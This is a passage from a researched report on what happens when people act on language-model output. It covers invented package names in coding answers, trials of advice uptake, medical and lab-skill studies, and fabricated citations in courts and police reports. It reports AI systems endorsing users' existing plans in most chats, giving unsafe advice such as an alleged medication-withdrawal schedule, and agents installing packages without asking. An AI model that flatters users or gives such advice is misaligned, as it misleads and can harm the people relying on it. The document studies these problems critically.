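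Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name recurred all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never recurred for 39%. A model therefore makes many of these errors consistently, so different users who ask the same question can receive the same wrong command.

Those models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer ones and collected 199,840 answers. His corrected analysis, published in November 2026, replaces his earlier figures with rates about a fifth lower. The earlier versions relied on an outdated list of packages. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. PyYAML, for example, appears in code as "yaml".

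| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented name | Python answers only | JavaScript answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

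The best of these matches the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%. The clearest change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now falls within the commercial range. The share of answers that contain an invented name matters more to a user than the share of names that are invented, and the programming language affects it most. A Python programmer would see an invented name in roughly one answer in 17 to 26, and a JavaScript programmer in one in 90 to 170.

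GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those prompts raises its rate from 2.15% to about 3.1%. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at its usual settings. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so all five models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. None of the models could look up a package before answering.

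Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of the Python packages it named, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6%. Spracklen and colleagues had measured a rate of 13.63% for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model across Python and JavaScript. The gap between the two studies' results for that size suggests that the prompts and the counting method affect these rates about as much as the choice of model does.

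### Whether anyone checks

A user can catch an invented package by reading the code, looking up the name or seeing the command fail. Most statements about how often people read the code or look up the name are based on impressions. Eriksen discovered the npx problem when a command in a project's documentation failed because its package didn't exist. He writes that if the package had existed, he would have approved the installation without a thought, and "Everyone does." The admission is notable from a security researcher, but he is guessing what he would have done and assuming everyone else would do the same.

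Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Package Hallucinations* that deadlines leave developers little time to check generated code. They also worry about "vibe coding", in which people build software from a model's suggestions without studying them closely. This concern is reasonable, but they did not measure it, and their experiments involved no users. The 2024 paper assumes that the people at risk install what the model names.

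That paper also cites earlier research in which programmers with AI help wrote less secure code and wrongly believed it was secure. If that finding holds, survey answers about how carefully people check their code will probably overstate how well they check it.

The repositories show that whoever was responsible for the Alibaba instructions missed the error in the huggingface-cli command, as did developers at Hugging Face, who had every reason to know the name of their own package. People who copied the react-codeshift instructions moved them into new folders and translated them into Japanese. One replaced npx with bunx, an alternative tool, in the same command that named the missing package. Apparently none of these people tried the command and corrected it.

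Such cases are a biased sample, because a search for surviving errors misses any wrong name that a developer noticed and fixed before saving. The repositories show that checking sometimes fails, even among experts, but researchers cannot use them to work out what share of users check.

Reading the code would not always help. The wrong command is "pip install huggingface-cli", and the right one installs "huggingface_hub[cli]", which arguably looks more like a mistake. Spracklen and colleagues point out that looking up an invented name, even with an automatic check against the registry, stops working once someone publishes a package under that name. A user can also simply ask the model whether a package is real. Three of the four models the researchers tested this way could tell names they had invented from valid ones more than 75% of the time.

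### Where the code stops

An invented package name usually matches nothing in the registry, so the installation fails and the user gets an error message to paste back into the chat. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names and found that 25 of them (1.1%) had packages about six months later. If those 25 names came up as often as the others, only about two to four answers in 10,000 would have included one of them. One of the 25 packages contained malware, two were empty, and he did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

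The estimate leaves out package names that had hosted malware before Churilov's tests. He found at least 23 such names that the models still suggested after the registries had removed the malware.

Exact execution strengthens this route but also limits it, because one wrong name can stop an installation. Code that runs but does the wrong thing is a bigger problem, because there is no error message to prompt the user to check it.

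According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, when Lanyado's models invented packages for two other programming systems, Go and .NET, an outsider could have claimed the name in only 2.9% and 21.2% of cases respectively. Go has no central registry, and many of the invented addresses already belonged to someone. The .NET registry reserves names that begin with certain companies' names.

Other code doesn't run because the user lacks administrator rights or company rules forbid it. Spracklen and colleagues note that many companies keep an internal registry of approved packages, though how well it protects them depends on how well the packages are checked. These barriers apply mostly at work. Someone who runs a script on her own laptop at home usually has full rights over it and no colleague reviewing the code, so code from the same AI answer can do more there than in an office.

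### Code that stays in use

Once code has passed these barriers, it can stay in use for a long time without anyone deciding to run it again. The react-codeshift command was in public repositories for three months before Eriksen claimed the name. A server that rebuilds a project will run an install command in the project's instructions each time until someone removes it, so one decision to paste the command can lead to many installs.

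This makes mistakes slow to disappear. Durnas reports that "unused-imports", a known malicious npm package, still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. She suggests that some developers were following AI advice, others already had the package in an existing project, and others had found it in old documentation. The download count does not show how many belong to each group. Correcting a model's answer would help only people who ask later, because the model cannot change code that earlier users have already saved.

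### When the assistant runs the code itself

Coding agents run the commands they write, so the user has a smaller role or none. Some agents ask for approval first, and the user only has to press a key. Durnas notes that others can install packages without asking.

Agents also make the newer download counts harder to interpret. Lanyado ran his experiment before coding agents were common, so the requests for huggingface-cli came mostly from people or from servers that people had set up. If the experiment were repeated today, the count would include requests from agents, as the react-codeshift count probably does, so it would be a poorer measure of what people do with a command from a chat.

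## Instructions that people carry out

Unlike a pasted command, written instructions have no effect until the user decides to follow them and manages to carry them out. Many people say they follow a chatbot's advice, but people who attempt something difficult with a chatbot's help often do no better than people who look things up in the usual ways.

### How many people say they followed the advice

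The uptake of 0.75 in the per-step calculation came from the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They studied 2,302 people who were broadly representative of UK adults. In July 2025 each participant picked health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that part of their life, and then spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed the model's advice.

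The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the conversation. Eight were about the participant's problem and combined three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and actionable advice, and whether the model could see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, participants chatted about a hobby or interest.

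Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Personalisation was the only setting that reliably changed this share, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. Asking the model for specific, actionable advice made no reliable difference, perhaps because its ordinary advice was already concrete enough.

People who discussed health were somewhat more likely to follow the advice than people who discussed careers (73.0% against 64.8%). Two or three weeks may not have been enough time for a career change, which takes longer than starting to walk after dinner. Both rates are below the overall figure, possibly because they come from an analysis of 1,698 participants.

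People followed advice about serious problems too. Participants were most likely to follow advice about problems of moderate severity and least likely to follow it for problems they rated very severe, but even then 62% reported following it. The researchers also used a language model to grade the stakes of the advice, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of participants followed the advice.

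The data support a weaker claim than Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that users do not adjust their reliance on a chatbot to what is at stake. The estimated effect of higher stakes on uptake was slightly negative (−0.08, with plausible values from −0.17 to 0.01), so a modest drop is quite likely. By the researchers' account, most of the conversations were also about relatively low-stakes matters. The stakes were not randomly assigned, so people with a lot to lose may have asked different questions and received more cautious advice.

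A second model also checked each message before participants saw it and replaced any that looked harmful, though a later manual review found that only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. The trial therefore measures how readily people follow mostly sensible advice. The evidence on bad advice is older and weaker. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), members of the public rated answers to other people's medical questions. They said they would be quite likely to follow AI answers that doctors had rated low in accuracy, and they could tell AI answers from doctors' answers only about half the time, no better than guessing. But they had no symptoms and did not have to act on the answers, so the study records what people think they would do.

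### What the hobby chats show

In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers had told the model to keep to the subject of these people's hobbies and had not asked it to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange.

The control is therefore a group that got different advice, so the gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of advice compared with none. Nor does it show that only 16% of people actually followed the advice on their problem. That would be true only if nobody in the control group actually acted on their advice, and someone who chats about baking and hears of a new bread recipe may well bake it.

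Still, the 59.5% rate after small talk suggests that the question was easy to say yes to. Twenty minutes of conversation can contain a dozen suggestions, and a participant who tried just one could honestly answer yes. Others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, a possibility Luettgau and colleagues raise.

Some people would have done the same thing without the conversation, such as a regular walker whose chatbot recommends walking. But participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to report following it, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The 75.6% is probably the share of people who did at least one thing they connected with the advice, plus an unknown number who said they had followed it only to be polite.

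### Halfway to the recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people followed advice, rather than only whether they did, using a task in which people could follow it partially. In spring 2024 they asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All 400 had workplace pensions in which the employee chooses the investments and bears the risk. After making a first choice, each saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Each received a real bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (at most a little over 20 US dollars), based on a computer simulation of their final portfolio.

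Half of the participants saw an aggressive recommendation, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products. The other half saw a conservative one, with 5% in the same product. The researchers placed every portfolio on a line between the two:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

A, C and p are the lists of percentages in the aggressive, conservative and chosen portfolios, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one position 1. The pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average positions, which is the share of the difference in advice that shows up in what people chose. In a simpler case, if one group sees advice to hold 10% in shares and another sees 50%, and they end up with 20% and 35% respectively, the pass-through is 15/40, or 37.5%.

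The real figure was almost the same, at 37% (confidence interval 30% to 43%). Part of the shortfall arose because only 81% of participants revised their portfolios. More of it arose because those who revised made, on average, only about half of the suggested change, although 95% of them moved in the direction of the advice.

These numbers help to interpret the 75.6% in the British trial. About 77% of the Korean participants (95% of 81%) moved towards the recommendation, and most of them could fairly have said that they followed the advice. The same behaviour could then be reported as an uptake of three quarters or as a pass-through of just over a third. The tasks were so different that the closeness of 77% to 75.6% is a coincidence, but many people can report following advice while doing much less than it says.

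In the Korean study, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who believed it revised their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference to pass-through.

The experiment made the advice unusually easy to follow because it showed the recommended percentages next to the boxes where participants typed their own. To change a real pension, an employee has to find the provider's website, log in and work out which form to use. Some of the 81% would presumably give up before finishing.

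### Popular advice, unchanged donations

Advice that people like doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody.

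People rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 140 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a real effect. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

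One explanation is the advice itself. When the advisers named a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. However, the AI gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 runs when the researchers put the decision to it directly. In conversation, its suggestions moved towards what users already had in mind, and it endorsed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

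That explains well why donations were similar after AI and human advice. It explains less well why neither group gave a different amount from people who got no advice, because the AI and human advisers both suggested more, on average, than people gave on their own. If participants had followed those suggestions, donations would have risen. But the AI named a sum in only 64% of conversations, and a user who is told her own plan is good has little reason to change it. She could truthfully report that she followed the advice even though it didn't change what she did.

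### Advice that draws on personal details

Personalisation raised uptake by about four points in the British trial, but the results of a later study were more complicated. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a profile from an intake survey, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information.

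After the first day, both personalised groups reported lower uptake of the advice than the group without personalisation, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot that used summaries had no earlier conversation to draw on that day. As the researchers note, it had the same personalisation instructions as the survey version, so the wording of those instructions may have caused the difference.

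Reported uptake rose in every group over the following days. It rose fastest in the survey group, where the initial gap shrank by an estimated half or a little more. Measuring uptake after a single conversation may therefore understate it among regular users. However, the analysis includes only people who completed all five days, and those who disliked the advice may have been more likely to leave.

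The study ended with a behavioural test in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted. In an exploratory comparison, the group whose chatbot had summaries of past conversations accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions. Together with the British result, this suggests that personalisation has a small effect on uptake, which depends on how developers implement it.

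### Why reports and paid choices differ

The usual argument for trusting incentivised behaviour over self-reports has some force here, because a participant who promises part of her possible winnings to charity will have less money if she wins, but she loses nothing by answering yes on a questionnaire. Self-reports also depend on memory. After three weeks, someone may believe he called his sister when he only intended to, or may have acted on a suggestion and forgotten where it came from.

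However, the paid experiments differ from the British trial in more than how honest their measurements are. Participants in the British trial brought their own problems, which they presumably wanted to solve, so in that respect the trial is much closer to how people use a chatbot. Researchers set the lottery and pension tasks, and nobody in either study had gone looking for advice. The British trial also gave participants time to act, whereas people made the pension and donation decisions within minutes of the advice.

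No study has yet let people bring their own problems, randomly given only some of them a chatbot, and then checked a record of what they did, such as whether a person with toothache saw a dentist within a month. Until one does, it seems fair to assume that most people who ask for everyday advice at least partly follow it, but it is unclear how many would have done the same thing anyway.

### Getting the right instruction

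A user who has decided to follow a chatbot's advice still needs it to fit her situation, and the model knows only what she types. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much goes wrong at this point. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The Oxford-led team then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond as if they were at home, by choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

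Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
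| Participant's final answer includes a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The drop between the first two rows comes from the conversation. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and the models sometimes misread what they wrote. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, and just 7 of those added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

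Participants then lost about half of what was left. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they would have done almost as well by choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know much about medicine also don't know enough to pick out its best suggestion.

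The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot groups did, with 1.76 times the odds. In these scenarios, using a chatbot made no significant difference to how often people correctly decided where to seek care, and only 43% of all answers were right. The chatbots did well when they had the complete facts.

The participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms. A real patient can say where it hurts and answer follow-up questions, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The models are also old by now. A newer model that asks for missing details could recover some of the first loss, but the user would still have to choose among its suggestions.

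Developers can't easily check this without recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated users did better than real users and only weakly predicted their results. Exam-style medical questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while people who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

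### Doing the work by hand

The medical study required no manual work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test of execution in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone through a series of biology laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers wanted to know whether such models would give untrained people skills that could be misused.

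Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With only nine successes, the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide (0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with models either cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Partial progress gives clearer evidence, which favours the models. In an analysis they added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, but the stages are not independent, because a person who gets further in a task has passed all its earlier stages too. The researchers put the probability of a real benefit at between 81% and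 96%, depending on the task.

One task stood out, with a success rate of 68.8% for people with models and 55.3% for people without. Participants had managed to get usable step-by-step instructions for that task. In another task, the models had to specify exact materials and often got them wrong. Participants with models first requested supplies sooner than the others but asked for the right things about equally often.

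Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool and how fast to move, which are hard to convey in writing. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models came to think the models helped less, while people who didn't have them came to think the models would have helped more.

The trial doesn't show what novices would achieve with the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger. It also doesn't apply to trained scientists who run experiments that a model proposes and report back, since they already have the manual skills these participants lacked.

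### A substitute for salt

Some harmful instructions take no skill to carry out. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. He recovered over a three-week stay.

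The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The man's doctors never had his conversation log, so what ChatGPT wrote to him is unknown. They inferred from the timing that he had probably used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors say was likely meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. The answer mentioned that context mattered, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* nonetheless reports as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap to him.

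On this evidence, ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a food ingredient, in which case the man followed dangerous advice exactly. Or it may have given a correct answer about chemistry or cleaning, in which case he did not follow the text closely, and the harm came from applying the answer to food. A warning or a question about his purpose might have helped in either case. He might also have found bromide without a chatbot, since he was already looking for a replacement and had studied nutrition at college.

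He had to make one purchase and then do something he did every day anyway. A longer plan may be just as easy to follow if each day's step is simple. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that a family alleges, in a lawsuit from October 2026, that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for their daughter to come off her epilepsy medicine before she died. The claims are unproven, and OpenAI has yet to answer them in court.

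### Which instructions people can carry out

Instructions are most likely to have their intended effect when they are short and familiar and need no special skill or materials. This conclusion comes from comparing very different studies, because none of them gave people easier and harder versions of the same instructions. Still, three quarters of people reported following everyday advice about their own lives, while only about one in twenty novices completed the core laboratory tasks after eight weeks with some of the best models available.

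Familiarity helps people fill gaps in the instructions and notice a step that looks wrong. But it can also make a mistake harder to notice. This may have happened to the man with the bromide, since shaking a white powder over food feels the same whatever the powder is.

Online shopping has made materials less of a limit on what people can carry out. Most people don't keep sodium bromide in the kitchen, but the man only had to order it online. Skill is harder to get, since someone who orders the tools for rewiring a socket can have them by tomorrow but will still have no experience of wiring one.

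The length of a task matters less when following half of the instructions still achieves something. A person who does two of the four weekly runs in a training plan still gets fitter, and an employee who moves her pension halfway towards a riskier portfolio takes on some of the extra risk. A half-finished wiring job, however, leaves the socket dead or dangerous. So a chatbot's advice can affect savings, diets and exercise even if people follow it loosely, while repairs and laboratory work usually need somebody who gets every important step right.

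## Text that people pass on

Someone who receives a chatbot's text from another person often doesn't know where it came from, unlike a beginner who follows a chatbot's wiring instructions. Suppose a tenant whose boiler has broken asks a chatbot for a letter and emails it to her landlord, who reads it as hers. If it cites a housing regulation, he will probably assume that she looked it up, and he will judge the letter partly by what he knows of her, such as whether she tends to exaggerate.

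Neither the tenant nor the landlord is well placed to catch a mistake. The tenant knows that a chatbot wrote the letter but may know nothing about housing law, and even a landlord who knows the law has no particular reason to suspect that a regulation in the letter is invented.

When someone sends a model's letter word for word, the recipient gets exactly what the model wrote, including any mistakes, and the letter may not express what the sender wanted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the planners, so she asks an AI system to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates her position, the planners will receive the wrong view under her name.

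A sender who edits the text can correct only the errors she recognises. The tenant may soften the tone but leave in the invented regulation. Her edits also make the letter sound more like her, so it is harder to tell that an AI drafted it.

When a person submits a model's text to an institution, for example as a court filing or a police report, it can trigger a formal decision. A court has to rule on a motion even if the judge finds it poorly written. Officials can also give a model's text legal force, for example when a judge signs an order that a model helped draft.

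Institutions usually have several people read a document before anyone acts on it. If three readers each had a 50% chance of spotting an error and checked independently, one error in eight would get through. But people check less when they trust the sender. If the second and third readers don't check because they assume the first already has, half the errors would get through.

### Speaking a chatbot's words

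Psychologists studied people who secretly pass on someone else's words long before anyone used a chatbot to write a letter. In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram had people repeat another person's speech aloud as they heard it. In one test, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who were repeating Milgram's words, and none of the teachers seemed to notice that the words weren't the children's own.

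Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot and called the combination of person and program an "echoborg". Their experiments are now dated because they used Cleverbot and similar programs, which soon lost track of a conversation.

In the experiment closest to everyday life, 41 people agreed to chat for ten minutes with someone they thought was another participant. A researcher in the next room listened through a hidden microphone and typed what they said into a chatbot. For 21 participants, the chatbot's replies appeared on a screen. For the other 20, the researcher read each reply into a microphone, and a graduate student sitting opposite the participant heard it through a hidden earpiece and repeated it aloud.

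Afterwards, before anyone had mentioned chatbots, 14 of the 21 people who had read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer program, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the student. Most of the others who met her had noticed something odd but attributed it to her. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some thought the study was about shyness or about how people talk to someone with a disability.

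Her presence did not improve the conversation. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their partner about equally human-like in both groups (2.7 face to face and 3.0 on screen), but they felt less comfortable face to face (3.4 against 5.5). Corti and Gillespie suggest that people expect more understanding from a person than from a screen, so the chatbot's lapses bothered participants more face to face.

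In another experiment, the researchers told 58 people that their partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or only pretending to. The words always came from a chatbot, Cleverbot. Despite this warning, 22 of the 28 people who met their partner in person thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who saw only text.

Having a person speak the chatbot's words did much less to disguise it when people could compare it directly with a human. Corti and Gillespie had 41 people question a chatbot and a person at the same time and then decide which was which. All 21 who read the answers on a screen chose correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two students speak them.

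In a follow-up study, Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people tried harder to clear up misunderstandings when they heard a chatbot's words from a person and did not know their source. These listeners help make up for the chatbot's muddled answers by asking questions until the answers make sense.

Today's models write fluently, so recipients have far less to explain away than these participants did. But people now pass on most AI output in writing, so recipients don't see a reassuring face. A familiar name at the bottom of an email may have a similar effect, though the experiments did not test that.

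### Messages that users seem to send unchanged

Large collections of chats include requests for text to send to other people. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to sort 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to find those that might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions at odds with their own values.

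In one group of conversations, people asked Claude for romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. Users asked "what do I respond", accepted the answer with few or no changes, and came back for the next one. In conversations where users handed over important personal decisions or actions, Claude most often helped by writing complete scripts like these, and the most common subject was personal relationships.

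The researchers could see only the chats, so they write that users "appear" to use the messages verbatim. A user who types "I'll send this" and later comes back to discuss the reply has very probably sent something, but she may have edited the message first.

Some users did say what happened. The researchers found signs that users had acted and later regretted it in 0.018% of conversations (confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. In about 50 of these cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

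Sharma and colleagues call the figure a likely lower bound. Users who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, or may not realise until years later that the message misrepresented them. The software examined each conversation separately, so it would also miss regret expressed in a new chat. These are good reasons to think it missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the figure. The rate is so low that wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of the total.

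The study's 0.018% is not an uptake rate, because it leaves out messages that people sent without regret. Satisfied senders have little reason to return and report, and their messages would not count if they did, because the researchers were looking for actions that conflicted with the user's values. The researchers also looked for regret only in conversations that their software had already rated as a moderate or severe risk. An ordinary email about a boiler would get the lowest rating, so they would not have checked whether the user sent it.

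### Invented cases in court

Court records show more of what happened after people passed the text on, because judges write down what they found wrong with it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist, though in some of them nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database listed 1,455 decisions in mid-May, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

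*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The best known is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

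The lawyers in Mata missed the error in their own filing, but their opponents and the court caught it. The system is supposed to work this way, since each side in a lawsuit has a reason to check the other's citations. The database can't show how often this checking succeeds, because it includes a false citation only if a court notices it and mentions it in a decision, and nobody knows how many filings include text from a model.

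The database also contains little information about which tools people used. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and found a named tool in only 117. Some of those tools were research products made for lawyers, so the cases do not all concern ordinary chatbots.

People may pass on AI text without having asked a chatbot for it. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England, apparently after an AI response appeared in her internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

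Invented citations may have become less common. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent counts could still rise, since Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them. He largely credits the decline to better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, that supports his explanation. Researchers tried old prompts on 20 models and found that the new ones almost never invented references. But Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

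The mistakes that remain may be harder to catch. Anyone can look up whether a case exists. But Hicks points out that someone has to read a real case carefully to find that it doesn't say what the filing claims, and noticing a needless concession requires a lawyer who knows the client. Fewer invented citations could therefore mean that filings contain fewer errors, or only that the remaining errors are less obvious.

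### When officials pass the text on

A false citation in a judge's order can take effect at once, without first having to get past a judge as one in a lawyer's filing does. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court in Mississippi that temporarily blocked state restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and declarations from fictitious people. People became suspicious only after the court had issued the order.

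The district court said that the errors were "clerical" and had not affected its main reasoning. The federal appeals court disagreed. In October 2026 it threw out a later injunction in the case and ordered a different judge to take over.

In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The document was a victim personal statement, which is supposed to describe the harm to the court in the victim's own words. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, describes how the Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. The officer wanted the statement to be persuasive, Copilot supplied the words, and the mother's name gave them an authority that neither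 the officer nor Copilot had.

Another police force used Copilot with much wider consequences. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham had to decide whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police sent a report to the city's safety advisory group, which advises on public events. V2 Radio's *Police chief apologises for 'erroneous' Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that the police report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. On the group's advice, the city council announced on 16 October that Maccabi supporters would be banned from the Villa match, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police*.

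The error passed every check before the decision. By the time police leaders gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, they knew the match was fictitious, but they blamed a Google search. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, also told MPs that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter in January 2026. PC Gamer quotes him as writing that he had learnt of Copilot's role while preparing for an inquiry by the police inspectorate. The force therefore took about three months to trace the false sentence to its source.

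It is less clear how much that sentence mattered. The national football policing unit had warned government officials on 2 October of a significant risk of disorder involving Maccabi fans. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, conducted about 20 interviews and reviewed some 200 documents before writing to the Home Secretary in January, according to its *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Its preliminary view was that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. If so, the council might well have banned the fans without the invented match. Maccabi announced on 20 October that it would not take tickets, so some fans would probably have stayed away anyway.

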